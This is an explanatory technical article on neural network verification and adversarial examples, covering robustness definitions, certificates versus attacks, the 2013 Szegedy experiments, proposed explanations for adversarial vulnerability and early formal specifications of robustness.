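# Certifying neural networks against adversarial examples, from the 2013 discovery to present-day guarantees

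## Classifiers, small perturbations and what it means to verify a network

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematical statements about how a trained neural network behaves. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, names robustness as the most studied of these statements. Robustness means that a small change to the input should not change the output. Interest in it grew after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a barely visible change to an image could make an accurate network misclassify it. An input slightly altered on purpose to cause such an error is called an *adversarial example*. Testing can find adversarial examples, but no amount of testing can show that none exist near a given image. A proof that none exist there is called a *certificate*.

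### Scores and margins

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a list of scores, one per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A grey image has one input number per pixel, and a colour image has three (red, green and blue). The grey images of handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard practice dataset, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so a classifier for them takes 784 numbers and returns ten scores. Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

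The network alternates two kinds of step between input and output. A linear layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, sums them and adds constants. A ReLU then applies max(0, z) to each result, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, write one round of this as ẑ = Wz + b followed by z = ReLU(ẑ); the last linear layer has no ReLU after it, and its outputs are the scores. Training sets the weights W and the constants b, which then stay fixed. Without the ReLUs, the network would be a single linear function, whose worst case is easy to find. Each ReLU adds a kink, so the network follows different linear formulas in different regions of inputs, and a large network has an enormous number of regions.

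The *margin* is the score of the right class minus the highest other score, so the prediction is right when the margin is positive. If the minimum margin over all permitted small changes to an input is above zero, none of those changes can alter the prediction. A verifier doesn't need to find the exact minimum, because any positive lower bound on it is enough. As *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes, the network is then safe from every attack within the permitted set, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

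A toy network that can be checked by hand takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁). Class A scores h₁ and class B scores h₂ + 0.1. At the input (0.6, 0.2), A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.1, so if A is the correct class, the margin is 0.3. If each number can move by at most 0.1, the worst reachable input is (0.5, 0.3), where A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.1, so A still wins. If each can move by up to 0.2, the input (0.4, 0.4) is reachable, where A scores 0 and B wins with 0.1. The scores can first tie when the limit is 0.15, because the margin shrinks by 2 units for every unit that both numbers move towards each other. A verifier does the same calculation for a real image, but with thousands of inputs and far too many ReLUs to work through by hand.

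### How far is a small change?

Defining a "small" perturbation requires a distance measure and a limit, usually written ε. The *perturbation set* contains every input the guarantee must cover, normally everything within distance ε of the original image. The network has *local robustness* at that image if it predicts the same class for every input in the set.

Two distances come up repeatedly. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The choice matters even for the toy network, whose prediction flips at 0.15 in ℓ∞ but only at about 0.21 in ℓ2 (0.3 divided by √2). Albarghouthi illustrates the difference with a handwritten 7 that has a small white dot added to its black background. The dot puts the image at distance 1 from the original in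 both measures. But an ℓ∞ limit of 1 also allows the all-black and all-white images, which are clearly not sevens, while an ℓ2 limit of 1 allows only a few pixels to change by a large amount.

ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits can't be compared by their numbers alone. An ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, lets all pixel values change at once, each up or down by as much as 8 grey levels. An ℓ2 limit of 1 is numerically about thirty times larger, but it allows a much smaller change when spread evenly over a large image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet photographs, has 150,528 values, so each would move by 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026, which is two thirds of a grey level. Changing every value in such an image by 8 grey levels gives an ℓ2 distance of about 12.

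An ℓ2 limit of 1 also permits changing a single value from 0 to 1 instead of spreading the change evenly. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 forbids such a large change to any one value. So neither set of allowed changes contains the other, and a certificate for one does not carry over to the other at these sizes.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, settled on limits that much of the field uses. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes, they are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 (about 2.3 grey levels per value if spread evenly). For ImageNet, the ℓ∞ limit is 4/255. These limits are meant to be small enough that a picture keeps its true label anywhere inside the set. Whether they are is a judgement about pictures and human vision, which no verifier checks.

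### Proving something about every input

People were proving things about programs well before anyone trained a deep network. Albarghouthi traces the practice to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the factorial. Such a proof requires a mathematical definition of the correct answer. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a cat, so nobody can prove that a network recognises cats correctly. Researchers instead verify narrower properties that they can define mathematically.

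*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) states the general problem as checking whether a network f satisfies a property of the form "for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds". For local robustness, P(x) means that x lies within ε of a given image, and Q(f(x)) means that the predicted class is, for instance, "dog". An input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q is a *counterexample*, which for local robustness is an adversarial example.

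Verification is hard because the property must hold for every allowed input. Even with only whole grey levels, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 around a single CIFAR-10 picture allows up to 17 settings for each of 3,072 values, and the number of combinations has about 3,780 digits. Testing them all is infeasible, so a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, has to reason about whole regions of inputs at a time.

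A verifier can return one of three answers: proved, counterexample, or unknown. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field's annual contest scores them. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or running out of time earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it and looking at the output. A false "proved" is much harder to catch because, for most tasks, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. The error comes to light only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

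A verifier answers "unknown" mostly because it works with bounds that are looser than the network's true range of scores. Albarghouthi gives an example with two classes. If the verifier can show that, over the whole perturbation set, the score of class 1 stays between 0.1 and 0.2 and that of class 2 between 0.3 and 0.4, it has proved that class 2 always wins. If the bounds are instead 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.15 to 0.4, they overlap and the proof fails. Class 2 may still always win, because the bounds contain every score the network can produce but may also include some it cannot, such as 0.15 for class 2.

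A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete. Verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so in practice every known method that is both sound and complete can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual response as choosing whether to give up soundness, completeness or finishing in reasonable time. Early tools gave up speed. Many later ones gave up completeness, which seems the right choice for a safety guarantee, because a sound but incomplete verifier may fail to prove that a robust network is robust but will never certify a fragile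 one.

Some methods offer a statistical guarantee instead of a strict proof, and the word "certificate" covers both. Li and colleagues count the statistical methods as verification too, provided the chance of certifying a non-robust input stays below a small threshold fixed beforehand, such as 0.1 per cent.

### Attacks and certificates

An *attack* addresses the same question by searching for an adversarial example. It usually uses the gradient to find which small change to the pixels would lower the margin fastest, takes a step in that direction while staying within ε, and repeats. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

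A successful attack proves that a network is not robust, because anyone can run the adversarial example and check the result, but a failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness. Croce and colleagues warn that an unsuitable attack, or a good one with a badly chosen step size, makes a model look more robust than it is. A certificate proves robustness, but failing to obtain one does not prove that the network is vulnerable unless the verifier is complete and has had time to finish.

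Over a whole test set, this gives two numbers with the truth somewhere between them. True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set, and for networks of practical size it is generally out of reach. *Empirical robust accuracy* is the share on which a particular attack fails, and it can only be too high. *Certified accuracy* is the share that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has certified at the stated ε, and it can only be too low. In order:

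certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report results for two networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. They trained one on adversarial examples alone and the other with an extra term that makes its robustness easier to prove.

| Training | Correct on unchanged images | Correct under AutoAttack | Certified |
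|---|---|---|---|
| With a term for certification | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Adversarial examples only | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |

For the network with the extra term, the true figure is known to within less than one percentage point. For the other network, it could be anywhere from roughly zero to 41.99 per cent. The attack results suggest that this second network may well be the more robust of the two, but these numbers are not enough to confirm it. The "about 0%" is itself a rough estimate, because Melis and colleagues ran the verifier on only the first ten images, for 1,000 seconds each, and it proved none of them robust. A verifier that could handle a quarter of all images would still fail on ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

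The headline figures in this field are mostly upper bounds on robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a review of 186 models from RobustBench, lists 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack for the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255. The leaderboard gives no certified lower bound. Croce and colleagues left these bounds out because, they argued, they often fall far below the true value for networks not trained with certification in mind. That is a fair reason for a leaderboard, but it means that a new attack can lower any entry, with no proven limit on how far. So far the corrections at the top have been tiny. AutoAttack put one leading model from 2021 at 66.58 per cent, and an evaluation with one more attack lowered this to 66.56.

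The counterpart of certified accuracy for a single image is its *certified radius*, the largest ε for which a method has certified that image. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) finds it by trying a grid of values from 0 to 16/255 and keeping the largest at which every lower bound on the margin is positive. The nearest adversarial example may lie well beyond that radius, and tighter bounds or a finer grid may give a larger certified radius.

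A certificate applies to one input, one perturbation set and one fixed network. A certified accuracy of 35.84 per cent describes only the test images already checked, and a new image requires another run of the verifier. A larger ε or a retrained network also requires a new proof. Local robustness does not depend on the true label. A function that always answers "dog" is locally robust at every image and every ε, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10 per cent because only one test image in ten is a dog.

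## The 2013 experiment that found adversarial examples

Before 2013, researchers generally assumed that neural networks were locally robust, meaning that they would correctly classify a picture nearly identical to a training picture, and did not test for it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found this assumption implicit in a common argument for deep learning. The argument was that a deep network can recognise an object from a viewpoint absent from its training pictures, even though the new picture differs from all of them in almost every pixel. People who made this argument took for granted that the network would also handle the easier case of nearly identical pictures.

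The assumption is that, for some small radius ε, the network gives x + r a high probability of the correct class for every training input x and every change r with ‖r‖ < ε. Many older techniques rest on the same smoothness assumption, including kernel methods, which classify a new input by its similarity to stored examples. The assumption seems reasonable for images, because a change too faint to see doesn't turn a picture of a bus into a picture of something else. Szegedy and colleagues tested it by searching for small changes that make a network misclassify an image.

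### Searching for the nearest misclassified image

Let x be an image with m pixel values between 0 and 1, f(x) the label that the network gives it, and l some other label. Szegedy and colleagues posed this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The task is to find the shortest change, in ℓ2 distance, that makes the network assign the wrong label l and still leaves a valid image. A verifier tries to prove that the network is locally robust at a given ε, which is true whenever ε is smaller than the length of the shortest such change over all wrong labels.

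Solving the problem exactly is hard. The label f(x) stays constant as a pixel changes and then jumps, so it gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise c|r| + loss_f(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Training normally reduces the loss, which is small when the network confidently answers l. The loss varies smoothly with the pixels. Backpropagation, which computes how the loss depends on each weight during training, can also compute how it depends on each pixel. This makes it possible to reduce the loss by changing the image while keeping the weights fixed.

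The number c sets how much the search pays for distortion. For each value of c, Szegedy and colleagues ran L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients, in a box-constrained version that keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. They then varied c to find the smallest change that still produced the label l. (They describe this as a search for the minimum c. With c multiplying the size of the change, as in their formula, the closest image should come from the largest c that still works.)

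If the loss were convex, with a single valley, this method would find the closest adversarial example. A neural network's loss has many valleys, so the search can return one that is farther away. The size of each distortion in the paper is therefore an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

### Success on every image

Szegedy and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in three kinds of network. The first was AlexNet, the leading ImageNet classifier of the time. The second was QuocNet, which had about a billion parameters and had learned without labels from some 10 million YouTube images. They trained a car detector on its features. The third was a set of small MNIST classifiers. They report finding an adversarial example very close to the original for every sample on every network.

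On AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065. The researchers chose the paper's printed examples at random, and AlexNet labelled all of the altered pictures "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The researchers magnified the differences between the original and altered pictures tenfold to make them visible in print.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" measures distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n), where n is the number of values. Multiplying by √n converts this to an ℓ2 distance. MNIST images have 784 values, so the typical MNIST distortion of about 0.06 is an ℓ2 distance of 0.06 × √784, or about 1.7. The AlexNet distortion of 0.0065, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 1.7 grey levels out of 255. For an image with 150,528 values, that is an ℓ2 distance of about 2.5. The AlexNet changes are therefore larger in ℓ2 but roughly nine times smaller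 at each pixel.

The MNIST experiments covered several designs. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units each and ten outputs (100-100-10 for short) made no errors on its training images and 1.64 per cent on test images. An average distortion of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, were also vulnerable. One needed an average distortion of 0.062. Another needed 0.14, but its training had kept its weights so small that it misread 20 per cent of unaltered test digits. Adversarial examples were therefore not unique to deep networks, although early readers often thought they were.

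Random noise did far less damage, so testing with it alone would have made the network look very robust. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the same training images. This moves an image by about 2.8 in ℓ2, compared with 1.6 for the average adversarial change, yet the 100-100-10 network's accuracy was 100 per cent. Accuracy was 95 per cent at a standard deviation of 0.3, and still 51 per cent at a standard deviation of 1, when people can hardly read the digits.

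### The same images fool other networks

Szegedy and colleagues fed the adversarial examples they had computed for one network to the others, to test whether each network had its own random flaws from its training run.

The adversarial examples transferred unevenly across architectures. The linear classifier with very small weights got 21.1 per cent of the 100-100-10 network's examples wrong, but it gets 21.2 per cent of the *unaltered* training images wrong, so nothing had transferred. On the linear classifier with larger weights, the same examples raised the error from 6.7 to 28.9 per cent, which is a real effect. Examples made for the deeper 200-200-10 network fooled the 100-100-10 network 20.3 per cent of the time, but the rate in the other direction was only 6.6 per cent.

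In another experiment, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves to train networks on different data. They trained a 100-100-10 network and a 123-456-10 network on the first half, and a second 100-100-10 network on the other. All three misclassified about 2 per cent of ordinary test images. The researchers then computed adversarial versions of the test images for each network and measured the errors of all three networks on each set.

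| Images altered to fool | Error of 100-100-10 (half 1) | Error of 123-456-10 (half 1) | Error of 100-100-10 (half 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10 (half 1) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| the same, amplified to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| 123-456-10 (half 1) | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| the same, amplified to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| 100-100-10 (half 2) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| the same, amplified to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
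| Random noise of 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Without amplification, the changes transferred only weakly to the network with different training data, which had an error rate of 5.9 per cent against a baseline of 2.1. This is roughly what one should expect, because a search for the smallest change stops just past one network's decision boundary. If another network's boundary lies slightly further out, that network still classifies the image correctly. When the researchers stretched the same changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rose to 43 per cent, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The two networks were therefore vulnerable in similar directions, even though they had no training images in common.

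These networks were small, had no convolutions, and were trained on an easy dataset, and the transfer tables do not include AlexNet. But the result showed that overfitting to a particular set of images could not fully explain adversarial examples.

Szegedy and colleagues also mixed adversarial examples into the training data, continually replacing some of them as the network changed. A 100-100-10 network trained this way had a test error below 1.2 per cent, against 1.6 per cent with ordinary weight decay and about 1.3 per cent with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The gain appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. They measured accuracy on ordinary digits and did not report whether the network had become harder to fool.

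### A bound on how far the output can move

The paper also contains a short piece of mathematics that points towards certificates. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know how much a small change at the input can grow on its way through the network. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the most its output can move per unit of movement of its input. For layer k, it is the smallest number L_k for which

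‖φ_k(x) − φ_k(x + r)‖ ≤ L_k‖r‖

holds for every x and r, where φ_k is the function that the layer computes.

In a layer with weights W, constants b and a ReLU, the outputs for x and x + r differ by at most ‖Wr‖, because the constants cancel and the ReLU, max(0, z), never increases the distance between two numbers. The length of Wr is at most ‖W‖ times the length of r, where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. The layer's Lipschitz constant therefore satisfies L_k ≤ ‖W‖.

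A convolution is also a linear map, but its full matrix is very large. Szegedy and colleagues used a Fourier transform to break it into one small matrix per spatial frequency, then took the largest singular value across all frequencies. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each patch, have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

The layers act one after another, so their bounds multiply. If the first layer can at most double a change and the next can at most triple it, together they can enlarge it at most sixfold. For AlexNet, the five convolutional layers have bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and the three fully connected layers have bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4. The product is about 7.9 × 10⁵, excluding the normalisation layers, which have their own factors.

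A bound L for the whole network gives a certificate directly. If the list of scores moves by at most L‖r‖, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2 · L‖r‖, so no r shorter than margin/(√2 · L) can change the prediction. In the two-input network from the previous section, the weight matrix has a largest singular value of 2 and the margin at (0.6, 0.2) is 0.3, so the certified radius is 0.3/(2√2), or about 0.106. The prediction actually flips at a distance of 0.212, so the certificate is valid but covers only half the distance. It falls short because the bound allows for both ReLUs being active together, which never happens in that network.

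In AlexNet, losses of this kind compound over eight layers. Even with a generous margin of 10, the certified radius is only 10/(√2 × 7.9 × 10⁵), or about 0.000009. Changing one colour value of one pixel by a single grey level moves the image a distance of 0.0039, so the certificate wouldn't cover any other image that an 8-bit file can store. Adversarial examples turned up at a distance of about 2.5, and the bound doesn't establish whether any exist between the certified radius and that distance.

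Szegedy and colleagues wrote that a large bound doesn't show that adversarial examples exist, but "small bounds guarantee that no such examples can appear". Their paper thus made an argument for certification as well as making it look necessary. In verification terms, their method is sound but very incomplete, and it proved almost nothing about the network at hand. They proposed penalising each layer's bound during training. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) recounts how spectral regularisation, a family of training methods that keep singular values small, later took up the same idea. Other researchers built networks whose Lipschitz constants are small by design.

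### Earlier attacks on classifiers

By 2013, people had been attacking classifiers for about a decade. In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a spammer and the filter's designer. Each alteration to a message carries a penalty, and the spammer looks for the set of alterations with the lowest total penalty that gets the message past the filter. The designer adjusts the filter in anticipation. In 2013, a few months before Szegedy and colleagues, Battista Biggio and colleagues had already used gradients to evade support vector machines (a kind of kernel method) and small neural networks, including detectors of malicious PDF files.

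Szegedy and colleagues cite neither work. They compare their search to hard-negative mining, the computer vision technique of collecting the images a model gets wrong and training it further on them.

Szegedy and colleagues went beyond earlier work on spam and malware mainly in how small a change they needed and where it worked. A spammer can rewrite much of a message, and a malware writer can add anything to a file as long as it still runs, so neither needs the change to be invisible. Szegedy and colleagues showed that an invisible change was enough to make the best image classifier available give a wrong label of their choosing, on every picture they tried. The transfer to networks trained on different data was also new. The result also raised a question about learning itself, beyond the contest between attackers and defenders that earlier work had dealt with. A network that has really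 learned what a bus looks like shouldn't make this mistake even if nobody is trying to fool it.

### Why do adversarial examples exist?

Szegedy and colleagues saw an apparent contradiction in the fact that their networks did well on new test images but failed on images that looked the same. They guessed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that are extremely improbable, so a test set almost never contains one, but also dense, so there is one near virtually every image. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line even though a number picked at random is almost never rational. They said they had no deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur.

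The comparison can't be literally true. These networks' scores vary continuously with the pixels, so if a wrong class has clearly the highest score at one point, it also has the highest score throughout a small region around that point. The important question is how large those regions are and what shape they have.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that the regions where adversarial examples occur are large, and that they exist because networks are too linear, whereas others had suspected that networks were too nonlinear. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, an attacker can raise the sum by changing each value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the average size of a weight is a, the sum rises by ε × a × n. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no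 pixel changes by more than ε. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the sum rises by 3.9. Changes with random signs mostly cancel, and typically move the sum by about 0.14.

This also explains why noise was so harmless in the 2013 experiment. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a large total length, but it moves an image only about 0.1 in any one direction. If the nearest boundary were flat and 1.6 away, the noise would have to move the image 16 standard deviations towards it to cross it. The flat-boundary picture doesn't fit perfectly, because it implies that noise of 0.3 should almost never cause an error, and the actual error rate was 5 per cent. Some digits must lie much closer to a boundary than the average, or the boundaries must curve around them.

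Goodfellow and colleagues turned the idea into a single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its sign. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the attack raised the error rate to 99.9 per cent for a linear softmax classifier and 89.4 per cent for a maxout network (whose units each output the largest of several linear functions). Such a crude step would often fail if networks were as nonlinear as people believed. An ε of 0.25 is large, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them after the change.

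Goodfellow and colleagues also moved a single digit along the attack direction and found that the wrong answer persisted over a wide, unbroken range of ε, which is strong evidence that adversarial examples do not lie in tiny pockets. This also helps explain why they transfer between networks, since an attack needs only roughly the right direction, and networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time. The maxout network and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular stored points, agreed on 54.3 per cent of their shared mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that linearity did not account for every shared mistake.

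The linear explanation also doesn't account for every attack. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that attacks which take many small steps beat the single-step method. The extra steps would gain nothing on a linear function, so curvature matters at the distances attackers use.

The linear picture holds up well at much smaller distances. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) found that the error caused by an attack grows roughly in proportion to ε when ε is small. This was true of linear models, deep ImageNet networks and even a network that had memorised random labels. They attributed it to the gap between the two highest scores, which is close to zero on many images, so each small increase in ε causes a similar number of further images to be misclassified. At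 ε = 0.2 grey levels, too small a change for an image file to record, every ImageNet model they tested already lost 10 to 25 per cent in accuracy. Their theory explains the linear growth better than its slope, which still depends on how sharply the scores respond to changes in the pixels.

Linearity doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to so many faint patterns. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that these patterns are useful. According to the summary in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026), networks rely on "non-robust features", which predict the label on ordinary images but don't survive a small perturbation. Training rewards accuracy, whether or not it comes from the features that people use.

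The best evidence for this view comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They altered training images so that a network would take them for some wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on the result. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". Yet the new network classified unaltered images correctly far more often than chance. The only thing linking the dog pictures to cats was the faint pattern added by the attack, so that pattern must also occur in pictures of real cats. Networks trained on different images would therefore learn the same patterns and share the same weaknesses, as the networks trained on the two halves of MNIST did. The patterns are useful only on average, though. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models outperform standard ones, apparently because these non-robust features mislead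 the standard models.

More recent work looks for the mechanism inside the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space and packs in more features than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. On normal inputs, few features are active and this interference stays small. An attacker can nudge many features slightly so that all the interference adds up on one target.

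Gorton and Lewis passed 100 features through 20 hidden units in toy networks. They found that more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and that training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In a real image network, ResNet18, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, and only through an indirect measure. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack on a small linear network from the angles between its features. An ordinary gradient search found attacks that pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be identical). Attack transfer between networks rose from 5 to 98 per cent as their arrangements of features became more alike.

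They call superposition a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial examples. That seems right, because Goodfellow and colleagues had already used adversarial examples to raise the error rate of a logistic regression from 1.6 to 99 per cent. The model, which distinguished threes from sevens, had a single weight vector and so had nothing to superpose.

Researchers disagree about how much superposition real networks contain. The disagreement goes back to the 2013 paper's other claim, that single units carry no more meaning than random combinations of units. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in one language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two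 unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenges the broader conclusion. Cammarata also argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image network that first made it popular. If that holds for image classifiers in general, the superposition account will explain toy networks better than real ones.

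Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation instead. They consider all the inputs that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90 per cent confidence, including those that look like static to a person. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, these inputs form a region that extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas natural images of one class vary in only about 10 to 20. A "cat" region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every picture of a dog. Among 18 networks, the more robust ones had class regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the most robust.

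Part of this striking correlation may come from the method. Salvatore and colleagues sampled each region by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident. With a fragile network, a slight adjustment is enough, so the samples remain nearly random noise, which varies in every dimension. To that extent, the high dimension they measure is another sign of the fragility they want to explain. They acknowledge that there is no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

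## Writing robustness down as a property to prove

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that makes a network give it a wrong label. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest such change over all wrong labels, counting a tie for the highest score as an error. The network is locally robust at x for a limit ε exactly when d(x) > ε, because if d(x) ≤ ε, the smallest change gives an adversarial example inside the perturbation set.

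Attacks and proofs therefore bound the same number from opposite sides. An adversarial example found by an attack is at least d(x) away from the image, and a certified radius can't exceed d(x):

certified radius ≤ d(x) ≤ distance to any adversarial example found

The 2013 paper's methods put these two bounds at roughly 0.000009 and 2.5 for AlexNet. A complete verifier can narrow such a gap by binary search. It tests a value between the bounds, then raises the lower bound if it proves the network robust at that value, or reduces the upper bound if it finds a counterexample. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early complete verifier, placed the threshold for one input to an aircraft collision-avoidance network between 0.025 and 0.05. Each further query at the midpoint would halve that interval.

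### From a search to a specification

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, defined this distance as a property of the network, independent of any attack. They call it pointwise robustness and measure it in ℓ∞, where Szegedy and colleagues had used ℓ2:

ρ(f, x) = inf{ε ≥ 0 : f is not robust at x for ε}

A practical reason to define robustness formally was that researchers would train a network on the adversarial examples from one attack and then use the same attack to show that the network had improved. Bastani and colleagues retrained an MNIST network on examples from the 2013 search. It looked more robust when they tested it with that search, but not with their own.

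They also showed how to write a network as a list of constraints. A linear layer becomes a set of equations. A ReLU becomes a choice between two cases, one where its input is negative and its output is zero, and one where its input is at least zero and its output equals its input. Adding the limit ε and the condition that another class wins gives a system that has a solution exactly when an adversarial example exists. Solving the full system was intractable, so they searched only the region around x where every ReLU stays in the same case as at x, which makes the network linear there. A closer adversarial example may lie outside that region, so their method, like any attack, gives only an upper bound on ρ.

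Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, aimed for the lower bound. They noted that an image classifier has no formal specification in the usual sense, because it should ideally match human perception. Instead, the user specifies a region around one image in which every point must have the same class, and a set of "manipulations", such as scratches or a change of camera angle, that should not alter the decision. Their tool then searches the region exhaustively on a finite grid. *Reluplex* objects that such a proof holds only if the grid points correctly represent the continuous region between them. This matters less for 8-bit images, since a fine enough pixel grid would include every image that a file can store.

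Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, stated the property as a formula over continuous inputs, with N(x) for the predicted label and δ for the limit:

for all x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀)

They gave the solver the negation, which states that some x within δ of x₀ has a different label. If the solver shows that no such x exists, the formula is true.

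### Four definitions that sound alike

By 2021, papers on training and papers on verification were using "robust" for several different formulas. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compared four of them. In these formulas, x̂ is the original input, y is its true class, and f(x) is the list of outputs.

| Definition | What must hold for every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε |
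|---|---|
| Classification robustness | the highest output in f(x) is that of y |
| Strong classification robustness | the output of f(x) for y exceeds η |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖ |

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because x is never more than ε away from x̂. The converse fails because standard robustness allows the output to jump by δ after an arbitrarily small step, which Lipschitz robustness rules out.

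Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness when the outputs are probabilities and η is at least 0.5, since two classes can't both have more than half. With a lower η, the true class could have a probability of 0.4 while another class has 0.5. The strong version is meant for training, which needs a gradient to follow. The condition "the highest output is y" doesn't provide one because it is either true or false.

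Neither of the first two definitions implies either of the last two, or vice versa. Casadio and colleagues give the example of an image that a network classifies as a 7 with 51 per cent confidence. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49 per cent and the answer becomes 9, classification robustness fails even though the output has barely changed. If the small change instead raises the confidence to 91 per cent, classification robustness holds even though the output has changed a lot.

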